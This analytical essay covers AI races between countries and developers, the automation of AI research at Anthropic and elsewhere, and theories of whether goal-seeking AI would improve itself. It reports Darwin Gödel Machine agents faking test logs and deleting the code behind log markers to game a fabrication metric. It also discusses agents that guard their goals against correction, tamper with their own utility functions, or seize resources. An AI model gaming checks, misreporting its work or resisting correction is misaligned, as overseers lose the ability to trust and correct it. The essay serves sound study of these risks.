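Arbel and Tokson's main objection to the national argument is that an AI race has no end point. The space race could be won by landing on the Moon, but a country that builds a powerful AI system still faces a competitor that can build one later. They argue that no country can win in a lasting sense unless it conquers that competitor or permanently disables its research, and they think officials who have conquest in mind should say so.

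They also argue that a leading developer speeds up its competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. It disclosed little about how o1 worked, but competitors could see that the approach could succeed. Four months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, so the case is better evidence of how short a lead can be than of how much o1 accelerated R1.

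Followers can also use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude on a large scale. By its count, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and collected over 16 million exchanges. Theft is another route, and Arbel and Tokson consider company data centres easier targets than classified government facilities.

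The effect of leaks can be added to the accounting. Suppose the leading country speeds up by eight months and three quarters of the gain leaks. Its rival arrives six months sooner, and the lead grows by only two months. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead gives the United States room to "cash in" some of it for safety work. In this example, the country has given up eight months early on to gain two that it can spend later. In general, if a fraction λ of the gain leaks, the exchange is worth making only if

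$$b(1-\lambda) > a$$

where a is the safety value of an early month and b that of a late one. With three quarters leaking, a late month has to be worth more than four early ones.

Slowing down later might be more useful than slowing down earlier. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, whereas today's models can teach them a lot. But nobody has measured either the leakage or the relative value of the months, and the later months help only if the leader uses them for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current US administration would, and warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator at home.

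Leakage also has a benefit in the company version of the argument, because published safety methods spread too, and the Race to the Top depends on rivals copying them. In a field where knowledge spreads quickly, a company can therefore do more good by setting an example, though less by being ahead.

### Leads that can last

Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads have lasted for decades, including those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on advanced chips. They attribute those leads to industrial capacity, enormous investment and manufacturing know-how that outsiders can't learn from a paper. AI methods spread more easily, through publications, access to models and the hiring of researchers. But frontier AI needs the chips that lithography makes possible, so a country that loses its lead in methods within months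 can still keep its lead in computing power for years.

Recursive self-improvement might also make a lead last. Arbel and Tokson expect competitors to catch up once their own systems start improving themselves, because of diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. Their argument is weaker for a short period of very fast progress. Suppose the amount of research AI systems can do doubles every year. A leader that is six months ahead can do about 1.4 times as much as its follower. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same six months gives it 64 times as much. Even if that advantage is temporary, the leader could use it to do something its rival couldn't reverse.

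It is unclear what that would be. Arbel and Tokson point out that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks, which would make them hard for even a very capable AI to disable. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, expects Chinese labs to reach superintelligence soon after American ones unless the first system is immediately decisive, much as the United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb after four years.

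Unlike acceleration, export controls slow the follower without shortening the leader's timetable. In the displacement test, they can therefore widen a lead without reducing preparation time, provided that the leader doesn't respond by spending more on speed. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic benefits commercially when its rivals lack chips, but some of those rivals agree with it. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that bans on advanced chips were. Liang also said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. If methods improve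 sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, that disadvantage is equivalent to a delay of about five to nine months. Brookings puts the actual lag of the best Chinese models at "several months or more".

The Decoder reports that Anthropic cites an analysis putting the Chinese chipmaker Huawei's total computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If the hardware gap is that wide, the lag in models is surprisingly short. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese labs smuggling chips, renting American computing power in foreign data centres and distilling American models. Arbel and Tokson add that scarcity pushes Chinese labs to use computing power more efficiently, which suggests that controls may become somewhat less effective over time.

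Anthropic wants the United States to tighten its export controls and disrupt distillation so that democracies have a commanding lead by 2028. The US government has instead loosened its controls several times, including by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US hasn't consistently been racing. The sales fit the Action Plan's aim of having the largest AI ecosystem, but they help China catch up without giving anyone more time to work on safety.

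## Why developers hand AI research to AI systems

A developer with more chips than its rivals can train more models and serve more customers. Once AI systems can do AI research, the developer can also use those chips to run them as researchers. Good human researchers are scarce, take months to recruit and can leave for a competitor. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model as soon as it has the chips, and any improvement to the model applies to every copy.

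The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an attempt to compare the price of human and AI research. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each 1 percent speedup had taken people about 16 hours of work, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. On work like this, a developer saves money by switching to AI agents once they can find the same speedup for less. The six models METR tested made only small contributions, although each could spend up to $10,000. People had already optimised the code heavily, which made it a hard starting point for the models.

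Developers have been using compute for AI labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The share can't have been above 1% at the start, but those chips could have run experiments instead, so OpenAI evidently expects the labour to be worth a lot.

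Automating research can also bring compounding gains, because a model that is better at research can help build an even better one. Automating customer support, by contrast, saves the developer the same wages each year. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues credit the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" for this process. They dispute Good's "unquestionably", because each new idea may be harder to find than the last, or the machines may run short of something else they need.

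### Tools, scaffolds and successors

Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a short commentary on the same paper, note that some people apply the term to any feedback from a model's abilities to its own improvement, while others reserve it for fully autonomous or accelerating progress. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a more exact test. A system must help build a next version that needs less effort to make a similar improvement, or makes a bigger one with the same resources, and these gains must continue from each version to the next.

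AI can contribute to AI development at three levels. As a tool, it writes code or runs an experiment for a researcher, who decides what to keep. An agent can also rewrite its own scaffold (the prompts, memory, tools and control code around a model) without changing the model's weights. A model can also train its successor by choosing the data, designing the training and running it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes scaffold changes as faster and easier to reverse, and changes to the model itself as slower but more stable.

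### An agent that rewrites its own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that doing so will help. Such proofs can almost never be found for practical software. In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces the proof with a test.

1. The process starts with an archive containing one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files.
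2. A program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
3. A language model reads the logs of tasks the parent failed and proposes an improvement. The parent then edits a copy of its own code to add it.
4. The program tests the edited copy, or child, on programming problems.
5. If the child still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

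After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems in the team's sample from SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software, up from 20 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and a routine for generating several solutions and choosing the best. Keeping the weaker children helped, because some ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their own parents. The gains were smaller when the original agent wrote all the changes, so some of the improvement came from agents getting better at improving agents.

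Some agents also cheated. One wrote a fake log showing that it had run and passed tests. The researchers then gave the system the goal of reducing such fabrications, which they measured using markers in the logs that recorded real tool use. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the code that produced the markers, despite instructions not to. The researchers caught this because they could read every change in the agent's ancestry. A developer that automates research therefore has to spend part of what it saves on checking the results, and checking gets harder as the changes grow in number and complexity.

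Ren and colleagues recount that EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, relied on its user to discard the bad ones. They think modern agents still need better ways to verify their own changes. Their survey covers later systems that revise their prompts, memory, tools or entire scaffolds, and concludes that self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes into deployed products. But a better scaffold only makes better use of the model inside it. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 50 percent on SWE-bench with a fixed model, while newer models have come close to a full score, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

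### How much research Claude does at Anthropic

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, the company's research group on AI's effects on society, wrote that account in June 2026. As of May, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code still implies that coding agents make each researcher more than twice as productive.

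In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent said Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Favaro and Clark expect the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the model was very unlikely to be as useful as having all staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

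There is good reason to distrust such polls, because METR has found developers' own estimates of AI's benefits to be unreliable. In its early 2025 experiment, AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19 percent longer over their tasks. When METR (2026) repeated the exercise with later tools, the developers from the first study took 18 percent less time, but the confidence interval ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more, and some of the people and tasks that AI helps most had dropped out of the sample. These results are too old and uncertain to contradict Anthropic's figures for 2026, but they show that developers' impressions can differ greatly from measurements.

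Anthropic's tests of research tasks avoid the problem of self-reporting. In one test, Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. In another test, agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, running for a combined 800 hours and using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

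Judgement is harder to test. Favaro and Clark took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked Claude what it would have done next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. The figure for Anthropic's best model in November 2025 was 51 percent. But when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Claude may therefore be more useful for catching a researcher's mistakes than for replacing the researcher.

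Under Amdahl's law, any part of a job that doesn't get faster limits how much faster the whole job can get. If AI makes 90 percent of research ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes 5.3 times as fast. Even instant AI work would make it no more than ten times as fast. Anthropic has already met this limit, since its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. It now has Claude review every change as well, which removes some of the delay but also some of the human checking.

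### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information from the report, and it redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Readers therefore can't check much of METR's reasoning, though METR saw the evidence itself and accepts no payment for its assessments.

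The main public measurement of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models uses the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals, or its earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change.

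METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. If that is right and Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, its pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one. The 80 percent figure is the weakest part of the estimate, since progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, attributed an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, and METR thinks that other causes mattered more in late 2025.

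Full automation of AI research is still some way off. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's understanding that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers had seen signs that it soon might. Anthropic's models had become very productive tools and had begun to help build their successors, but people still directed the work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

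Doubling the rate of AI progress would require a much larger increase in research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that better methods are only one source of capability, so they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must have grown by the square of that speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold. The two estimates are close, but Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration, and the evidence for that is largely redacted.

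### When the gains compound

AI can double the speed of research once without making it faster and faster. Whether the gains compound depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research, compute stays fixed, and each doubling of the total research done so far yields r doublings of efficiency, the capability that a unit of compute can buy. To double efficiency again, the systems must multiply the total research by 2^(1/r). They are now twice as efficient, so they do research twice as fast. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes

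$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

times as long as the one before. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates the same kind of loop, with constant compute and AI labour that grows in proportion to the quality of the software. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
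|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 19 months | 98 months |
| 1 | 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.4 months | 25 months |

At r = 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 37 months. Real progress would hit some limit first, so the formula is useful for showing whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, but not for predicting where it ends. Even with r below 1, a developer could profit greatly from the first jump in speed.

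Nobody knows r well. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate it for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and find ranges that extend above and below 1. They warn that the measures of research effort and progress are very poor. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue more confidently from similar evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues get a value of about 1 by assuming that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

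The formula also assumes that AI labour can replace everything else that research needs. If compute for experiments can't grow and labour has an exponent of 0.55, the value Tadepalli uses, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.22 times as long, so progress slows down, and r would have to exceed 1.8 for it to speed up. Uncertainty about how much experiments limit research therefore matters as much as uncertainty about r.

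Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by asking how much one extra point on the Epoch index raises research productivity. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point added at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so even a fourfold productivity gain over that span, which they consider too high, is only 9 percent a point. Their paper predates METR's assessment, but Cotra's larger figure wouldn't change the answer much. If labour and experiments matter equally, ten times the labour is only about 3.2 times the research effort, or 7 percent a point over the same span. But these are averages, and the next point may add much more than earlier ones. If research effort had doubled over the last four points, each would have added 19 percent.

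### Experiments, judgement and temporary spurts

Economists have tried to measure whether labour can replace compute in AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Labour appeared largely able to replace compute in one of the paper's models, but not in the other, which accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier.

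METR's findings give a little evidence on whether compute limits AI progress. If extra labour has already doubled the speed of progress, as Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report*, compute can't be as tight a bottleneck as some economists thought. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, and that some of the best methods may be found only by training at a larger scale. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

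AI may also speed up only the parts of research that are easy to check. Suppose half the cost of training comes from code that agents can optimise and half from a process they can't improve. Even if the agents cut their half to nothing, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They think AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, as in making existing code run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model. Gains like the 52-fold speedup at Anthropic might not continue, since there is a limit to how fast a program can run.

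Human judgement could be another lasting limit. Favaro and Clark reply that most progress comes from small steps, such as enlarging a model, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that great ideas are years apart. That is a good reason to expect AI to speed up research, but a weaker reason to expect the speedup to last, because if agents run out of useful small steps sooner, the developer will need the next great idea sooner.

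### Why a small chance of compounding matters

A developer can act on the possibility that r is above 1 without believing that it is, because a small advantage in research speed would then produce a much larger lead. Suppose its rival does research 10 percent more slowly at every stage. Once the developer's efficiency has doubled ten times, it is 1.4 times as efficient as the rival if r is 0.8, but three times as efficient if r is 1.2.

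Suppose each of two developers can spend $10 billion on chips for automated research that will earn back $8 billion. Neither should buy them. But if a developer that buys alone also has a 5 percent chance of gaining a compounding lead worth $100 billion, taken entirely from its rival, then buying alone has an expected profit of about $3 billion. If both buy, they cancel out each other's lead and lose $2 billion each, but a developer that held back while its rival bought would expect to lose $5 billion. The developers are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and both buy. In this example, a chance of just over 2 percent of gaining the lead is enough to create the dilemma.

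Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows that when gains from AI self-improvement first begin to compound, the change can be too slow to distinguish from ordinary progress. Progress can also be very fast without compounding if a company has a lot of compute and staff. A developer that waits for clear evidence may therefore fall behind its rival, while one that acts early may spend billions on gains that never compound.

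Copying would make such a lead less valuable, but it could speed up the whole field. In Burtsev's model, gains compound if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 of a further improvement there and, through copying, 0.4 at the other. Neither company's gains would compound if it worked alone, but each improvement leads to 1.1 further improvements across the two companies, so the field accelerates even though neither can keep a lead for long.

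## Whether a goal-seeking AI would choose to improve itself

The system argument is about what an AI system would decide for itself, not a developer's decision to have its models work on their successors.

### Omohundro's argument

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in a conference volume in 2008, argues that a goal-seeking AI would choose to improve itself. In the accompanying talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro counts a system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however its builders made it. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games.

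1. A capable system can find changes to its software or hardware that would make it better at achieving its goal.
2. Such a change has a one-time cost and pays off over the system's whole future.
3. More resources help with almost any goal.
4. A change of goals would be a loss by the system's present goals.
5. So the system will try to improve itself and gather resources, while protecting its goals.

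Premise 2 depends on how long the robot will pursue its goal. Suppose it can stop playing for ten days to rewrite its search program, and then wins 5 percent more games a day. It wins more games overall only if it started with more than 210 days left. A robot built for a one-week tournament should therefore leave its program alone, but one that intends to play for decades should start rewriting at once, because an earlier improvement applies to more games.

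On premise 3, Omohundro (2013) points out in *Rational agents have universal drives* that the robot could use more computing power to search for moves and more money to hire chess tutors. Nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks, so he expects it to do both. That conclusion follows only if the robot also believes it would get away with it.

Premise 4 makes self-modification risky for the system. A book-loving agent that accidentally turned itself into a book-burning one would then work against what it had wanted. Omohundro therefore expects a system to study itself closely before changing anything, and to write its goals down as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how good it is. Inconsistent goals can waste a system's resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could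 keep buying tickets forever without ending up better off. A system that found such a loop in its own preferences would have a reason to remove it.

Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", though they are instrumental goals, and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He also thinks forbidding self-improvement is hopeless, because a system that couldn't edit its own code might build a second system to do the forbidden computation, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one.

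### Exceptions and doubts

Omohundro's talk gives three exceptions to premise 4. A system might have a goal about its own goal, such as maximising the time for which its stored utility function equals zero, and the best way to achieve that is to change the function. A system short of memory might delete parts of its goals that it never expects to use. And a system in a conflict might make itself want revenge even when this harms the system itself, and show this to its opponents, because an opponent who believes the threat will leave it alone.

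In 2013 he added bargains to the exceptions. A system that has run out of money might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that keep some of its old ones to avoid destruction. In all these cases the system still judges the change by its present goals. Bargains are the least exotic exception, because a model that expected its developer to replace it might prefer retraining that preserved half of its goals.

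Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They reason that an agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This seems right about what rationality requires, but it doesn't imply that agents will drop their goals. An agent that chooses actions by how well they serve its current goal will still avoid dropping that goal.

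Premises 3 and 5 are open to a different doubt. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, uses decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly selected desires would choose. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the result as a bias towards preserving one's desires and keeping options open, not a guarantee, and concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that something useful for one goal may not be useful for all of an agent's goals taken together. The paper makes this point about self-preservation, but it applies similarly to resources. For example, an assistant that wants both to finish its reports and to stay within its permissions would finish more reports if it stole a server, but it would be worse off overall because it would have broken its permissions.

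People who worry about superintelligence still commonly believe that a goal-seeking AI would choose to improve itself. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that AIs will improve themselves once they can, fixing whatever they regard as flaws. It also predicts that a system with several conflicting motives will decide, on reflection, that it would rather not have some of them. This second prediction weakens premise 4, since a system without settled goals has nothing definite to protect.

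### Which agents would change their own goals?

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned premise 4 into mathematics. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and also the utility function or the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that it will use at the next step. It scores each step between 0 and 1 and multiplies later scores by a discount factor γ, so the value of a plan is

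$$u_1 + \gamma u_2 + \gamma^2 u_3 + \dots$$

which can't exceed 1/(1 − γ).

One example is a chess program that types its moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to reset its utility function, so that every outcome gets the top score. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it calculates the value of doing so. Suppose it scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, wins 60 percent of its games, and has a discount factor (γ) of 0.9. Suppose also that after using the bug it would play carelessly and win 5 percent of its games.

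| Agent | Goals it uses to judge the future | Behaviour it expects of itself | Value of leaving its goal alone | Value of using the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have then | Its present policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Those it has now | Its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Those it has now | The policy it will have then | 6 | 0.5 |

Only the realistic agent has a firm reason not to use the bug. The hedonistic agent uses it because it values the top scores it will later give itself. Everitt and colleagues consider this type the most dangerous, since it may end up caring only about staying switched on to keep getting those scores. The ignorant agent doesn't realise that the command will change how it plays, so it is indifferent and may damage itself by accident.

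*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) proves a result about realistic agents, meaning those that foresee what a change will do to them and judge it by their present goals. If such an agent starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later adopts will be just as good by its original goals. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had proved something similar for agents that change themselves only when they gain by it, and the newer proof also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options. Omohundro's fourth premise therefore holds for realistic agents, but a developer can't assume that training will produce one.

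If the realistic agent's designers gave it the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant it to learn better values over time, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

More important for the system argument, the theorem gives no reason to expect self-improvement. Its proof is limited to agents that already follow the best possible policy, and these agents can't raise their scores by rewriting themselves. Only agents with worse policies could gain from doing so.

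### Small mistakes that grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied what happens when the agent is slightly imperfect. Their main case is an agent whose choices come within a small amount ε of the best expected value. They show that after t steps of possible self-modification, the agent's expected loss of future value, compared with keeping its first policy, can be as large as

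$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Discounting might lead an agent to accept a harmful rewrite of itself if the harm is far enough in the future. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a loss of 1 that is 22 steps away counts as about 0.1 today, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.1 might accept a rewrite that causes it. A loss of 10, which is everything the agent could hope to achieve, counts as less than 0.1 if it is 44 steps away. With a γ of 0.99, a total loss would have to be almost 700 steps away to fall within the same tolerance.

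Because the agent discounts the future, its loss is almost nothing by its own measure, but the people relying on it have lost a great deal if they cared about the distant future as much as the present and added the discount only to make the calculation manageable.

Other imperfections are less dangerous. An agent may have slightly wrong goals, mistaken beliefs or too short a horizon, but if it optimises perfectly, its losses stay within a fixed limit. For example, with an error of 0.01 in its utility function and a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, the value it achieves can never be more than 0.2 below the best possible. It keeps making the best choices by its own standards, so it doesn't rewrite itself into something it would consider worse.

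These results are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it, and they say that real agents may do much better. Still, any system that could gain from self-improvement is an imperfect optimiser, so it can deteriorate. A system that understood this would have reason to be wary of rewriting itself.

### Salib's reply

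The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a goal-seeking AI would have the same reasons to fear a more capable successor that people have to fear advanced AI. The successor may have different goals, it may want the resources the AI needs, and nobody knows how to give it the right goals. Salib uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how such a system would act, without assuming that it feels anything.

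Salib begins with an AI that makes paperclips and builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The steel collector takes apart the hardware that the paperclip maker runs on. Giving the stronger AI the same goal doesn't prevent conflict if that goal is "make as many paperclips as I can", because each system counts only its own paperclips and they compete for the same metal. He expects goals of this kind to be common, because training has to reward a system for what it does itself.

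The maker could instead have both systems judged by a single score, or retrain itself and become the successor. Salib thinks this fails too, because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that correlated with the rewarded one during training. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so the AI learned to collect them all. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

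An AI system that earned its rewards by bending wire into paperclips might come to value bending itself. Its successor might find that casting is faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but by the original system's values it would be wasting metal. The original system couldn't easily prevent this by copying its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of weights that it can't interpret any better than people can.

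### How likely must the goals be to survive?

Salib's reply doesn't mean that a system should never improve itself. Suppose a system has a 0.6 chance of achieving its goal as it is, and would have a 0.9 chance after an improvement, provided that its goals survive. If they don't, it has no chance. With q as the probability that they survive, it should improve only if

$$0.9q > 0.6, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

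A successor with other goals may also do damage, by taking resources for instance. If that would cost the system 0.5, or half of what success is worth to it, the condition becomes

$$0.9q - 0.5(1-q) > 0.6, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q > \frac{1.1}{1.4} \approx 0.79$$

The threshold changes a good deal with the system's present prospects and the size of the improvement.

| Chance of success now | Chance after improvement | Lowest acceptable q, harmless successor | Lowest acceptable q, successor that costs 0.5 |
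|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

A system that is already achieving its goals and would gain little from improving itself should do so only if it is nearly certain to keep those goals. If it is likely to fail anyway, it can accept even odds of keeping them. Salib's reply is therefore weakest for systems that expect their developers to shut them down or replace them soon, provided they could build their own successors in time.

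### Six orders and a plateau

Salib argues that the behaviour of real systems depends on the order in which they acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor with their own goals.

| Order in which the abilities emerge | What the system does | Danger to people, on Salib's first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk awareness, alignment | Improves, then stops until it has solved alignment | Moderate |
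| Improvement, alignment, risk awareness | Improves without stopping | High |
| Risk awareness, improvement, alignment | Waits until it has solved alignment | Low |
| Risk awareness, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can align and improve | Low |
| Alignment, risk awareness, improvement | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, improvement, risk awareness | Improves as soon as it can | High |

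He expects easier abilities to come first, and thinks recognising the risk is the easiest. It requires only an understanding that one has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. Deliberate self-improvement also requires advanced knowledge of machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because few of the possible capable successors would be aligned. Humans fit this pattern, since most can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment.

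That makes the third row the most likely. Salib predicts that capabilities will level off when AI systems reach roughly human level, at least if the systems "have any say". People would then have a chance to solve alignment first. If the AI solves it first, capabilities will start rising again, and the successors it builds will serve its goals, which may differ from ours.

Salib also thinks the dangerous orderings are less alarming than they look. If alignment usually came before self-improvement, it would have to be the easier problem, and people, who can already improve AI, should be close to solving it. If alignment usually came before risk awareness, systems would have to become aligned without anyone trying. Salib finds it hard to see how they could then share their maker's particular values, and thinks they would more likely settle on universal moral principles. He hopes these would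 resemble human ones, and much of his argument here depends on that hope.

The part of Salib's argument about risk awareness is also weaker than it looks. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own code without assessing whether the new versions would share its goals. Salib reasonably excludes such tool-like systems, because his argument is about systems that act on an understanding of their own goals. But this means a good deal of self-improvement could happen before his argument applies. He also cites GPT-4's ability to explain the risk, but a model can explain a risk without having any goal that the risk threatens.

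Progress has not plateaued so far, and METR found that Anthropic's progress was speeding up while Claude did much of the work. This is only weak evidence against Salib's argument, because Anthropic decides what Claude works on.

### Gans's model

In a footnote, Salib credits one earlier academic paper, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) by the economist Joshua Gans, with a formal treatment of the question. Gans reached a similar conclusion with a narrower argument. He imagines an economy without property rights, in which any agent can take everything from a weaker one. An AI that wants paperclips begins with no strength. If it could build up strength by itself, and each increase brought in more resources than it used up, the AI would end up taking everything.

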